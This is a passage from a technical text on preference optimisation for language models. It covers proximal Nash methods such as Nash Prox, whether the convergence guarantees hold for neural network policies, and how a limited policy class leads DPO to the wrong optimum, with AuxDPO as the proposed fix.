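Refreshing the reference policy makes sense if the aim is a Nash policy and the inner training gets reasonably close to its equilibrium before each refresh. Liu and colleagues suggest it for cases where a weak reference limits the policy. They point out that DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps when training its R1 reasoning model. That training used ordinary rewards, so applying the same schedule to a preference game would mean using win rates as the rewards.

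The drawback is that $\beta$ no longer limits how far the policy ends up from the initial model. In the example with a 60% majority, the favoured response's probability approaches 100% whatever $\beta$ is. Refreshing the reference therefore loses the initial model's variety and the protection a fixed reference provides against an unreliable preference model.

### Two anchors

Training can have the stability of a proximal step without giving up the fixed reference. Tiapkin and colleagues keep the usual penalty for leaving $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with weight $\beta$, and add a second penalty, with weight $\beta_m$, for leaving the previous policy $\pi_k$. The next policy is the equilibrium of the game with both penalties:

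$$\pi_{k+1,i}\propto\pi_{\text{ref},i}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\beta_m)}\;\pi_{k,i}^{\,\beta_m/(\beta+\beta_m)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{(P\pi_{k+1})_i}{\beta+\beta_m}\right).$$

When $\pi_{k+1}=\pi_k$, the second anchor drops out and the formula becomes the equilibrium condition for the original penalty. The method therefore converges to the regularised equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$, while COMAL and MPO are designed to reach the Nash policy.

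The second anchor makes each inner game easier to solve by raising the total KL weight to $\beta+\beta_m$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta_m=1$, the total is 1.1, and repeating best responses solves the inner game. Each repetition cuts the largest logit error by more than half. Tiapkin and colleagues added the anchor because their guarantee for simpler self-play training with parameterised policies requires a large enough KL weight.

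They proved that the outer steps satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_k)\le\left(1+\frac{\beta}{2\beta_m}\right)^{-k}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0)+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures the error of the inner solutions. With $\beta=0.1$, cutting the first term to a hundredth takes 95 outer steps if $\beta_m=1$, but only 12 if $\beta_m=0.1$. The smaller weight saves outer steps at the cost of harder inner games. In the three-response game, an exact outer step multiplies deviations by

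$$\frac{\beta_m}{\sqrt{(\beta+\beta_m)^2+a^2/3}},$$

which is 0.89 for $\beta_m=1$ and 0.33 for $\beta_m=0.1$. Both are considerably better than the guarantee.

The second term in the bound is an error floor that more outer steps do not lower. At an exact inner solution, all responses to a prompt have the same penalised win rate, which is the win rate minus the penalties. The error $\varepsilon$ is the square of half the largest difference in penalised win rates, averaged over prompts. For a floor of 0.01, the penalised win rates of any two responses to a typical prompt, even very rare ones, must differ by no more than about 1.4 percentage points with $\beta=0.1$, or 0.14 points with $\beta=0.01$.

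A constant inner error is acceptable here because the fixed reference pulls the policy toward the regularised equilibrium at every outer step, so the effect of old errors fades. COMAL has no fixed reference, so its theorem requires the inner errors to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

### Nash Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues call their practical version Nash Prox. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a preference model compares them. Let $h_{\text{ref}}$ be the usual margin relative to the fixed reference, and $h_{\text{target}}$ the margin relative to a second, slowly changing model called the target. If each comparison produces a winner and a loser, the loss is

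$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\beta\,h_{\text{ref}}+\beta_m\,h_{\text{target}}}{\beta+\beta_m}-\frac{1}{2(\beta+\beta_m)}\right)^2\right].$$

This is the IPO loss with a blend of two references. Setting $\beta_m=0$ gives online IPO, in which the model trains on its own fresh responses with only the fixed reference.

The exact scheme would copy the current weights $\theta$ into the target after solving each inner game. Nash Prox instead moves the target a little after every gradient step:

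$$\theta_{\text{target}}\leftarrow(1-\kappa)\,\theta_{\text{target}}+\kappa\,\theta.$$

The target is then a moving average of the weights over about the last $1/\kappa$ steps, which corresponds to the length of one inner game. If $\kappa=1$, the target always equals the current policy and the second anchor has no effect. If $\kappa$ is close to zero, the target hardly moves and progress is slow. Tiapkin and colleagues got better results by lowering $\kappa$ during training. In one experiment they used $\kappa_t=1/(0.3t+1)$, so at step 1,000 the average covers about the last 300 steps.

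In the three-response game, a moving-average target also damps the rotation. With tabular policies and infinitely small steps, the policy spirals inward for every positive $\kappa$ and $\beta_m$, even when $\beta=0$. This makes the substitution plausible, but the convergence theorem does not cover it, because the theorem assumes that the target stays fixed during each inner game and that each inner solution is accurate enough. Nash Prox has no separate inner games and does not measure the error $\varepsilon$, so the bound gives no error floor for it.

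For a tabular policy, averaging logits gives a geometric mixture of past policies, the kind of anchor that several KL penalties create together, but averaging a neural network's weights generally does not produce such a mixture.

The guarantee for the complete algorithm also relies on clipped gradient estimates, batches that grow during training, and an operation after each step that keeps the policy well behaved. The Nash Prox loss and updates include none of these. Even for the exact scheme, the proof requires conditions on how the policy depends on its parameters. Tabular softmax policies satisfy these conditions, but a neural network may not.

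## Whether the guarantees hold for neural network policies

Almost all the convergence theorems in the previous sections concern a tabular policy. Their proofs use four things that a network with shared weights lacks:

| What the proofs use | Where it matters | What happens with a network |
|---|---|---|
| Independent control of each response | Updates that multiply each probability by its own factor | Changing one response's probability changes others |
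| Exact or nearly exact inner solutions | INPO, SPPO, ONPO and COMAL | Training stops after a limited number of gradient steps |
| A problem that is convex in whatever training adjusts | Proofs based on strong monotonicity | The game is not convex in the weights |
| Uniform samples over all responses | EGPO's gradient steps | Almost all strings of tokens are meaningless |

Some recent theorems, such as the bound in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, allow for approximation in the preference model but not in the policy. These results bound the damage that a flawed preference model can do. They give no reason to expect gradient steps on a network to converge, even if every win rate is exact.

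### One gradient step on shared weights

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, and let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the responses' logits with respect to $\theta$. Suppose that one gradient step on a tabular policy would change the logits by $\Delta$. By the chain rule, a step on the same loss with the same learning rate changes the weights by $J^{\top}\Delta$. To first order, the logits then change by

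$$K\Delta,\qquad K = JJ^{\top}.$$

Each entry of $K$ is the inner product of two responses' gradients, the same kind of overlap that causes likelihood displacement. If all the gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, $K$ is the identity matrix and the network reproduces the tabular update. If some gradients are not perpendicular, $K$ mixes the changes intended for different responses.

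For example, suppose that in the three-response game the logit gradients for A and B have an inner product of 0.8, while C's is perpendicular to both and all three have length 1. As before, the policy gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, with $\eta=1$ and no KL penalty. Tabular mirror descent lowers B's logit by 0.04, raises C's by 0.04 and leaves A's unchanged. In the network, lowering B's logit also lowers A's by 0.032, so A's probability falls to 39.2% even though its win rate is exactly average. An extragradient update on the weights gives A, B and C probabilities of 39.1%, 29.2% and 31.6%, compared with 39.6%, 29.0% and 31.4% for the tabular version. EGPO's convergence theorem applies to the tabular update, so it does not cover an extragradient update on a network's weights.

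Mixing alone does not make training unstable in this game. Because $K$ is symmetric, it stretches the policy's circular path into an ellipse but adds no outward push. While $K$ stays constant, small deviations behave as they would in a table with about half the step size. In the long run, each extragradient update shrinks them by 0.7%, compared with 2.6% for the table at the full step size, and each mirror descent update increases them by 0.7%. Stronger overlap slows training much more. With an inner product of 0.99, the extragradient method needs about 13,000 updates to cut a deviation to a hundredth of its size, compared with 178 for the table. In a real network, $K$ also changes as the weights change, so this calculation is of little use for predicting a long run.

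### EGPO's uniform samples

EGPO replaces each inner minimisation with a single gradient step, which removes one of the four gaps, but the exact equivalence requires uniform sampling. For a given opponent, let $g_i$ be the gap between response $i$'s current logit and the value at which the EGPO loss is zero. If both responses in each pair come from the uniform distribution, the gradient closes every gap at the same relative speed. If both come from the current policy, the gradient for response $i$ is

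$$4\pi_i\,(g_i-\bar g),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gap under the policy. For the same distance from that average, a response with probability 0.001 gets one five-hundredth of the pull on a response with probability one half. Against a fixed opponent, a tabular policy would still have the same target, but it would approach it along a different path, which the theorem does not cover. For a network that cannot close every gap, the choice of samples also affects which gaps remain.

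A response sampled uniformly from all possible responses would almost certainly be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues therefore aim for a uniform distribution over meaningful responses. Since nobody can list these, they instead sample from the current model with a top-k setting of 10 and a temperature of 2. At each position the sampler keeps only the ten most probable tokens, takes the square roots of their probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one.

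The result is flatter than the model's own distribution but still far from uniform. If one token is 100 times as probable as another, the sampler picks it 10 times as often. Over ten such choices, picking the more probable token every time is still 10 billion times as likely as picking the other every time. Responses that contain a token outside the top ten never appear. The sampling distribution also changes with the model, whereas the derivation keeps it fixed.

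A gradient step matches EGPO's update only if its learning rate grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which makes the rate too large to use for a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues consider uniform sampling impractical for language models, and Zhou and colleagues themselves leave function approximation to future work.

### How accurate the inner training must be

INPO, ONPO and COMAL keep their inner problems and solve them approximately. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues worked out how good such an approximation must be for games that are well behaved as functions of a model's outputs, but not of its weights (*Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, 2024). Squared error has this structure outside games, since it is convex in a network's predictions but not in the weights that produce them.

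Let $u(\theta)$ be the outputs and let $F(u)$ hold the players' gradients, with signs such that each player improves by moving along $-F(u)$. If training controlled the outputs directly, it could move them from $u_t$ to $u_t-\eta F(u_t)$. D'Orazio and colleagues use that destination as a regression target, which gives the surrogate loss

$$\ell_t(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\big\|u(\theta)-\big[u_t-\eta F(u_t)\big]\big\|^2.$$

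The target stays fixed during the inner training, so any optimiser that works for regression will do, including Adam, which is standard for neural networks. The inner training may stop as soon as

$$\ell_t(\theta_{t+1})-\ell_t^*\;\le\;q^2\,\big(\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t^*\big),$$

where $\ell_t^*$ is the lowest loss that the network can reach. Here $q$ is the inner error ratio, which D'Orazio and colleagues write as $\alpha$, and has nothing to do with the $q$ of the previous two sections. If the network can reach the target exactly, $q$ limits the remaining distance as a share of the intended step. Halving that distance means cutting the loss to a quarter.

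Their theorem assumes that the set of possible outputs is convex and that the solution does not lie on its edge. It also needs two constants: $\mu$, the strong monotonicity constant (written $c$ in the section on regularisation), and $L$, the fastest rate at which $F$ can change. Each outer step then multiplies the squared distance from the solution by at most

$$1-2\eta(\mu-qL)+(1+q^2)\,\eta^2L^2.$$

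The exact step pulls the outputs inward with strength at least $\mu$, and the inner error can push them outward with strength at most $qL$. If $q<\mu/L$, the inward pull is stronger, and a small enough $\eta$ makes the whole factor less than 1. This gives linear convergence in the number of outer steps. The theorem does not bound the number of inner gradient steps, because fitting a network to a target can be intractable in the worst case.

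The permitted error shrinks as training approaches the solution because the intended steps also shrink. COMAL's theorem instead sets the limit on error in advance, and this limit falls as $1/t^4$ regardless of how training progresses.

### A game that diverges when each inner loss is halved

For an ordinary loss with a suitable step size, any $q$ below 1 is enough to keep reducing the loss, even if it is not convex in the outputs. In a game, an inner error can undo the progress of every step. D'Orazio and colleagues show this with two numbers, $x$ and $y$. One player picks $x$ to minimise

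$$\tfrac12x^2+xy-\tfrac12y^2,$$

and the other picks $y$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, and the gradients are $F(x,y)=(x+y,\;y-x)$. An exact step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2$, so it converges for any $\eta$ below 1.

Now suppose that the inner training misses its target and lands on

$$(x,y)\;\to\;(x-\eta y,\;y+\eta x).$$

The error is $\eta(x,y)$, whose length is $\eta$ times the distance from equilibrium. The intended step is $\sqrt2$ times as long, so the ratio of error to intended step is $q=1/\sqrt2$, and the inner training has halved its loss every time. But the error turns the step to a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$, so training diverges for every positive step size.

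This is exactly where the guarantee ends. In this game, $(F(u)-F(u'))\cdot(u-u')$ equals $\|u-u'\|^2$, so $\mu=1$. $F$ lengthens every vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so $L=\sqrt2$ and $\mu/L=1/\sqrt2$. The same construction works for any mixture of inward pull of strength $\mu$ and rotation of strength $\omega$. An error that cancels the pull then has $q=\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+\omega^2}$, which is again $\mu/L$. A theorem that uses only $\mu$ and $L$ therefore cannot allow a larger $q$.

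### What this suggests for preference training

D'Orazio and colleagues did not study preference optimisation, so what their result means for it is a matter of inference. Near the uniform policy in the three-response game, the KL penalty pulls the logits inward with strength $\beta$, and the preferences rotate them with strength $a/\sqrt3$. The limit on the inner error ratio is then

$$\frac{\mu}{L}=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^2+a^2/3}}.$$

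With $a=0.4$, this is 0.40 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.043 for $\beta=0.01$. Each round of inner training would have to remove more than 84% of its excess loss in the first case and 99.8% in the second. A few gradient steps may not remove that much, particularly when the penalty is weak. A steadily falling inner loss doesn't prove stability, since the loss fell by half in every round of the diverging example. Developers usually can't measure $q$ directly, because they don't know the lowest loss the network could reach.

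These figures assume the worst direction of error. If the inner training moves the outputs straight toward the target and stops halfway, $q$ is 0.5, but the only effect is a smaller step. Gradient descent on a network with constant $K$ stops short by different amounts in different directions. By the symmetry argument above, this too slows training without turning the step as in the example. Errors from outdated information, such as momentum that Adam carries over from the previous inner problem or samples from an old policy, are more worrying. In a cyclic game, they push the policy outward, as they do in mirror descent.

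The theorem also doesn't cover the full preference game. The gradient of the KL penalty grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so $L$ is infinite if the outputs are probabilities. If the outputs are logits, strong monotonicity fails at some points when $\beta$ is small.

Sampling noise makes the requirement stricter. With noise, D'Orazio and colleagues guarantee convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution if $q<\sqrt{\eta\mu}$ and $\eta\le1/(10L)$, for networks whose outputs are unrestricted. Smaller steps reduce the noise but, under this theorem, require more accurate inner training.

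### A theorem about the weights themselves

Tiapkin and colleagues analysed a method that needs neither an inner loop nor uniform samples, self-play policy gradient. It draws two responses $y$ and $y'$ from the current policy, sets $p=1$ if $y$ wins and $p=0$ if it loses, and takes a descent step along

$$\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)\left[\tfrac12-p+\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right)\right].$$

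When the policy equals the reference policy, both log-ratios are zero. If $y$ wins, the bracket is $-\frac12$, so the step favours $y$ over $y'$. The bracket is zero when the margin between them reaches $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, the IPO target. Apart from a constant factor and the clipping of extreme values, the update is a gradient step on the online IPO loss, so the theorem also applies to online IPO.

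The theorem measures error by how far the best opponent's win rate, after penalties, exceeds one half. This is half the duality gap of the regularised game. Shared weights and the lack of convexity remain as obstacles, and the theorem deals with them through these assumptions:

- The total change in response probabilities is at most $G$ times the distance that the weights move.
- Against a fixed opponent, the gradient of the policy's loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the weights move.
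- A policy that an opponent can exploit has a gradient that is not close to zero. More exactly, the squared length of the gradient, plus an allowance $\varepsilon_{\text{PL}}$, is at least $2m$ times the error.
- Training may correct the weights after each step, for instance to keep probabilities away from zero, provided that the correction does not make the policy easier to exploit.
- Gradient estimates have little bias, and their noise shrinks as the batch grows.

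The condition on the size of the gradient is an approximate Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which replaces the assumption of convexity. A non-convex loss can have flat regions where training stalls at a poor policy. The inequality rules these out, up to the allowance.

If $\beta m\ge G^2$ also holds and the gradients are exact, each step of size $\frac{1}{2L}$ multiplies the error by at most $1-\frac{m}{4L}$, until the error reaches a floor of $\frac{3\varepsilon_{\text{PL}}}{2m}$. The result applies to the last policy that the weights produce, rather than to an idealised tabular policy.

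The floor comes from function approximation. For a tabular policy, $\varepsilon_{\text{PL}}$ is zero because training can always move the policy toward the best response. A network may be unable to make the combination of changes this requires, so its gradient can vanish while some opponent still beats it. Further training does not remove this part of the error.

### Why the theorem needs a large KL weight

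The condition $\beta m\ge G^2$ arises because the policy is its own opponent. A gradient step improves the policy against its previous version, but the new version then becomes the opponent, which changes the best response. $G$ limits how much the opponent can change in one step, $m$ measures how much progress a step makes, and a larger $\beta$ makes the best response less sensitive to the opponent. If the condition holds, the progress from a step is larger than the shift in the best response.

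The constants in the paper make this condition very demanding. For a tabular policy with three responses and a uniform reference, $G=1$ and

$$m=\frac{\beta\,e^{-2/\beta}}{144},$$

so $\beta$ must be about 13 or more. At that value, the odds between any two responses in the regularised equilibrium differ from the reference by at most 8%. The policy would hardly learn anything.

The condition is much stricter than necessary in the three-response game. Near the uniform policy, an exact self-play gradient step of size $\gamma$ is the same as regularised mirror descent with $\eta=\gamma/3$. With the step size from the theorem, small deviations shrink to zero for any $\beta$ above about 0.002. Tiapkin and colleagues say they don't know whether the condition is necessary in general or a by-product of the proof. A similar algorithm that works directly on probabilities does not need the condition.

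### Batches that grow during training

Gradient noise does more harm in self-play than in training on a fixed objective. When the objective is fixed, the error from a noisy step is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so shrinking the learning rate removes it. In self-play, a noisy step also moves the opponent, which adds an error proportional to the learning rate. With a constant batch size, the noise would therefore leave an error floor even if the learning rate went to zero.

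The theorem solves this with a learning rate that falls as $1/t$ and a batch size that grows in proportion to $t$. In the tabular case without prompts, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ updates and $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. For policies with prompts and shared weights, the general guarantee is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates and $1/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons, so a tenfold smaller error may require 10,000 times as many comparisons. The tabular rates also apply to these policies if the reference policy rarely gives any response an extremely small probability.

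### Which policies satisfy the assumptions

Tiapkin and colleagues verify the assumptions for two classes of policy, tabular softmax policies and Fisher non-degenerate policies with compatible features. Tabular softmax policies need a correction after each step, because the softmax makes a rare response's gradient very small. Without a floor on the probabilities, no fixed $m$ would work. The correction raises any probability below the floor and subtracts the amount added from the response most over-represented relative to a fixed distribution. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the correction never makes the policy easier to exploit.

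The Fisher class allows shared weights. Non-degeneracy means that moving the weights in any direction changes the policy by at least a minimum amount, measured by the smallest eigenvalue $m_F$ of the Fisher information matrix, the average of $\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^{\top}$ over prompts and responses. Compatibility means that a linear combination of the gradients $\nabla\log\pi$ can reproduce the changes in log-probability that the game requires, with a small error $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$. This error is the square of the worst error on any response to a prompt, averaged over prompts. With exact gradients, the floor for this class is $3\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}/\beta$. The reference policy must also not give responses extremely low probabilities on too many prompts, and the gradient of $\log\pi$ must have length at most $M$.

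For this class the condition on the KL weight becomes

$$\beta\ge\sqrt2\,\frac{M^2}{m_F}.$$

The average squared length of the gradient is the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues. The matrix has one eigenvalue per parameter, each at least $m_F$, so $M^2/m_F$ is at least the number of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would need $\beta$ to be at least 10 billion, which would fix the policy at its reference.

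### What the proximal version changes

With the second anchor from the previous section, the condition applies to the total KL weight of the inner game, $\beta+\beta_m$, instead of to $\beta$ alone. A developer can therefore keep $\beta$ small and make $\beta_m$ large, and the policy still converges to the equilibrium for the original $\beta$, up to the error floor from function approximation.

The outer method requires the penalised win rates of all responses to be nearly equal, but the inner training only makes the gradient with respect to the weights small. To complete the proof, Tiapkin and colleagues assume that a small gradient in the weights implies a small discrepancy in the win rates, and show that both classes of policy satisfy this assumption. The number of updates and comparisons is then of the same order as for the plain method.

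However, the orders of magnitude don't show how many rounds the guarantee can require. With three responses and $\beta=0.1$, $\beta_m$ would have to be at least 12.9. Cutting the first term of the outer bound a hundredfold would then take about 1,200 rounds, compared with 95 for $\beta_m=1$. For a model with 7 billion parameters in the Fisher class, $\beta_m$ would be about 10 billion, and the same reduction would take roughly 900 billion rounds, each with its own inner training. The proximal version no longer forces the policy to stay near the reference, but for a language model its guarantee takes effect far too late to be useful, so the practical value of the second anchor has to be established by experiments.

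### Does a transformer meet the assumptions?

The best argument that it comes close is that large networks can fit almost any outputs. D'Orazio and colleagues cite experiments in which networks learned even random labels on their training data. If a network can produce any outputs, then the set of possible outputs is convex, every surrogate loss can reach zero, and a modest number of gradient steps may be enough to make $q$ small. Tiapkin and colleagues similarly argue that an expressive enough model can keep $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ small.

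But fitting a finite training set is much easier than controlling every response. A model can change all its logits independently only if $K$ is invertible, which requires at least as many weights as outputs. A model with 7 billion weights has far too few, since even one prompt has $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The model generalises because similar responses share weights, so a network that controlled each response independently would learn nothing about one response from comparisons of others.

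Another difficulty is that the softmax violates a common assumption in this field, as D'Orazio and colleagues point out. The assumption is that a model's outputs always respond to changes in its weights at a rate between two fixed positive limits. But when one response has nearly all the probability, changing the logits hardly changes the probabilities. D'Orazio and colleagues also proved that a smooth model can satisfy the assumption only if its outputs are unbounded, and probabilities are bounded.

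Fisher non-degeneracy fails for many networks because different weights can give the same policy. This happens with the low-rank adapters that Tiapkin and colleagues used to train their language models. An adapter represents a change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. The Fisher matrix therefore has an eigenvalue of zero, so no finite KL weight satisfies the condition and Tiapkin and colleagues' theorem does not cover their language model experiments.

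A gradient has no component in a direction that leaves the policy unchanged, so this failure is less damaging than it looks. A different proof could ignore such directions and require only that $K$ be well behaved. But because of the shortage of weights, that proof could cover only a small set of responses.

The guarantees may be a rough guide to how a large transformer behaves on responses that training samples often, because the model may follow the tabular update closely there if the steps are small and the inner training is accurate. The theorems offer almost no protection for responses that training rarely or never samples, and likelihood displacement shows that probability can move to such responses.

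## How a limited policy class changes what DPO converges to

Training can converge smoothly and still end at a worse policy than the one it started from. The convergence theorems for games concern whether training reaches a given equilibrium, but with DPO the policy that minimises the loss may itself be the wrong one. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by maximising KL-penalised reward over every possible policy, and a network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent the solution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee worked out what DPO converges to in that case in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025).

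### The closest rewards a policy can express

Every policy implies a reward for each response, $r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, up to a constant. A tabular policy can imply any rewards at all, while a policy with fewer parameters can imply only some of them. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds with true rewards $r^*$, and that the data contain $n_{ij}$ comparisons of responses $i$ and $j$. Once random variation in the labels averages out, DPO minimises

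$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma(r^*_i-r^*_j)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(i)-r_\theta(j)\big)\Big),$$

where each KL term compares the true chance that $i$ beats $j$ with the chance that the policy implies. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a weighted projection of the true rewards onto those that the policy class can express. If some policy in the class implies $r^*$, every term is zero there and the counts have no effect. Otherwise some error remains, and the counts determine which pairs the policy fits well.

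If the reward model is accurate and training finds the optimum, RLHF produces a policy whose reward is at least as high as the starting policy's, whatever the policy class. This is because the starting policy has no KL penalty, so a policy that maximises reward minus penalty must at least match its reward. DPO lacks this safeguard because it minimises errors in preference probabilities, and a policy can reduce those errors while lowering its reward.

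### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta\propto(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1).$$

The policy starts at $\theta=0$, where all three responses are equally likely and the mean reward is 1. Raising $\theta$ makes $y_1$ more likely and $y_2$ less likely. One could think of $\theta$ as a preference for long answers, with $y_1$ long, $y_2$ short and $y_3$ of average length. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ have higher true rewards than $y_3$, but the policy cannot represent this because no value of $\theta$ makes both of them more likely than $y_3$.

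DPO's result depends on how often the data compare each pair:

| Comparisons of $y_1$–$y_2$, $y_2$–$y_3$, $y_1$–$y_3$ | $\theta$ | Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

These figures are easy to check. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(-1)-\sigma(2\beta\theta)\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(\beta\theta)\big]=n_{23}\big[\sigma(2)-\sigma(-\beta\theta)\big].$$

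Gopalan and colleagues do not state $\beta$, but $\beta=1$ reproduces both rows. The loss is convex in $\theta$, so this is the only minimum, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to it.

The reversal happens because $y_1$ beats $y_3$ in 73% of comparisons, and only a positive $\theta$ can fit that preference. The $y_1$–$y_2$ and $y_2$–$y_3$ comparisons both favour $y_2$, which a negative $\theta$ fits better. At $\theta=0$ these effects cancel if the data compare $y_1$ with $y_3$ about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs. Above that ratio, DPO makes the best response less likely. The ratio in the first row is 10, and collecting a million times as many labels in the same proportions would not change the result. The best response ranks below a worse one at the exact minimum of the loss, unlike in likelihood displacement, which arises during training while the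 margin still improves.

IPO reverses at the same ratio, because its slope at $\theta=0$ has the same sign as DPO's. With the skewed counts, it stops at $\theta=0.10$ with a mean reward of 0.969, so its bounded targets make the reversal milder but do not prevent it.

A weaker KL penalty makes DPO's reversal more severe. The loss depends only on the product $\beta\theta$, so $\theta$ becomes 4 with the skewed counts and $\beta=0.1$. The policy then gives $y_1$ 98% of the time and $y_2$ 0.03%, for a mean reward of 0.98. A policy in the same class that nearly always gives $y_2$ would have a mean reward of almost 2.

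### AuxDPO

To repair this, Gopalan and colleagues first approximate what RLHF would do with the same limited policy. If $\beta$ is large, the optimum lies close to the starting parameters $\theta_0$, and

$$\theta^*\approx\theta_0+\frac1\beta F^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^*(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big],$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix (if it has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place). The rewards enter only through the average on the right. Adding a number $\delta(y)$ to each reward therefore leaves the optimum unchanged as long as $\mathbb E[\delta(y)\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]=0$. In the example, this condition means that $y_1$ and $y_2$ get the same addition.

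Their method, AuxDPO, trains such additions alongside the policy. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\pi+\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l)\big).$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, AuxDPO splits the true rewards $(1,2,0)$ into $(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, which the policy can express, and $(1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$, which $\delta$ represents. The fit is exact, so the counts no longer affect the result. Both sets of comparisons lead to $\theta=-0.50$ and a mean reward of 1.20.

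For language models, AuxDPO uses two additions per training pair, one for each response, and replaces the exact condition with a penalty. With large models, the trainer computes this penalty one batch at a time. The extra gradients take much more memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, AuxDPO reserved about 81 gigabytes on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 for DPO.

Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. They trained it either on UltraFeedback or on part of MMLU-Pro itself, with a correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. DPOP is a variant of DPO with a penalty that encourages a higher probability for the chosen response. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

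| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

Training with DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the model's accuracy in five of the ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list. In history, for example, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO. They also measured how often models scored the chosen response above the rejected one. On RewardBench 2, DPO training on UltraFeedback raised this accuracy by 14% relative to its starting value for the models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, and lowered it by 8% for the model with 0.6 billion. AuxDPO raised it by 32%, 43% and 18%, respectively. IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO in one of the MMLU-Pro tests.

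### The large-β approximation

AuxDPO's optimum provably approaches that of RLHF as $\beta$ grows. In the example with $\beta=1$, the best policy in the class is at $\theta\approx-1.0$, where the mean reward is 1.42, so AuxDPO goes only halfway there. With $\beta=10$, its parameter is within about 5% of the optimum, but even the best policy then raises the mean reward only from 1 to 1.02. The guarantee is therefore accurate when training hardly changes the policy, but developers often use a much smaller $\beta$, about 0.1.

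DPO's failure in the example does not depend on this approximation. The policy is log-linear (its logits are linear in the parameters), so the implied reward differences are also linear and the calculation is exact for every $\beta$. A neural network's implied rewards are only approximately linear near the starting weights, and the example does not show how often such reversals occur in neural networks.

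### Is a network with billions of parameters limited?

A network has far too few weights to control every possible response independently (see the previous section), but the DPO loss includes only the responses in the data. The version of UltraFeedback that Gopalan and colleagues describe has about 340,000 pairs, so at most 680,000 responses, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters. Unless the responses' gradients are linearly dependent, the network could fit every pair at once, and there would be no trade-off for the counts to determine.

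By the same argument, if the gradients are independent, $\delta=0$ is the only solution that satisfies the condition exactly on the training responses, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues add a small term to the loss to keep $\delta$ away from zero. Their theory therefore does not directly explain the gains from training all the weights.

A short training run probably does impose a softer limit. The gradients of similar responses overlap, which slows training, so a single pass through the data may not fit every combination of preferences. The run would then behave like training with a smaller policy class, and a nonzero $\delta$ could nearly satisfy the condition.

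Gopalan and colleagues also trained only part of each network, down to the last block or a small adapter within it. Accuracy generally rose with the share of trainable parameters, but improved little once that share passed 75%, and AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO in the smallest settings. This is consistent with a capacity limit. AuxDPO's gains were also generally larger when the training and test data differed, which fits the same explanation because a model has to rely on shared features on new prompts. A dataset dominated by comparisons between mediocre and poor answers could then teach the model to favour a feature that the best answers lack, as the skewed counts do in the example. Neither result shows that limited capacity is the main cause of DPO's errors in large models.

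### Sampling affects speed in one case and the destination in the other

In online DPO, the trainer chooses which responses to compare, and so controls the weights in the projection. For a tabular policy, this choice affects only how fast training converges, as long as the sampler covers every response. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) measured the error as the largest gap between a true reward difference and the one the policy implies. With rewards between 0 and 1, exact gradients and a suitable step size, uniform sampling reduces the error to at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ updates. A sampler that depends on the current policy reduces it to at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the two bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002.

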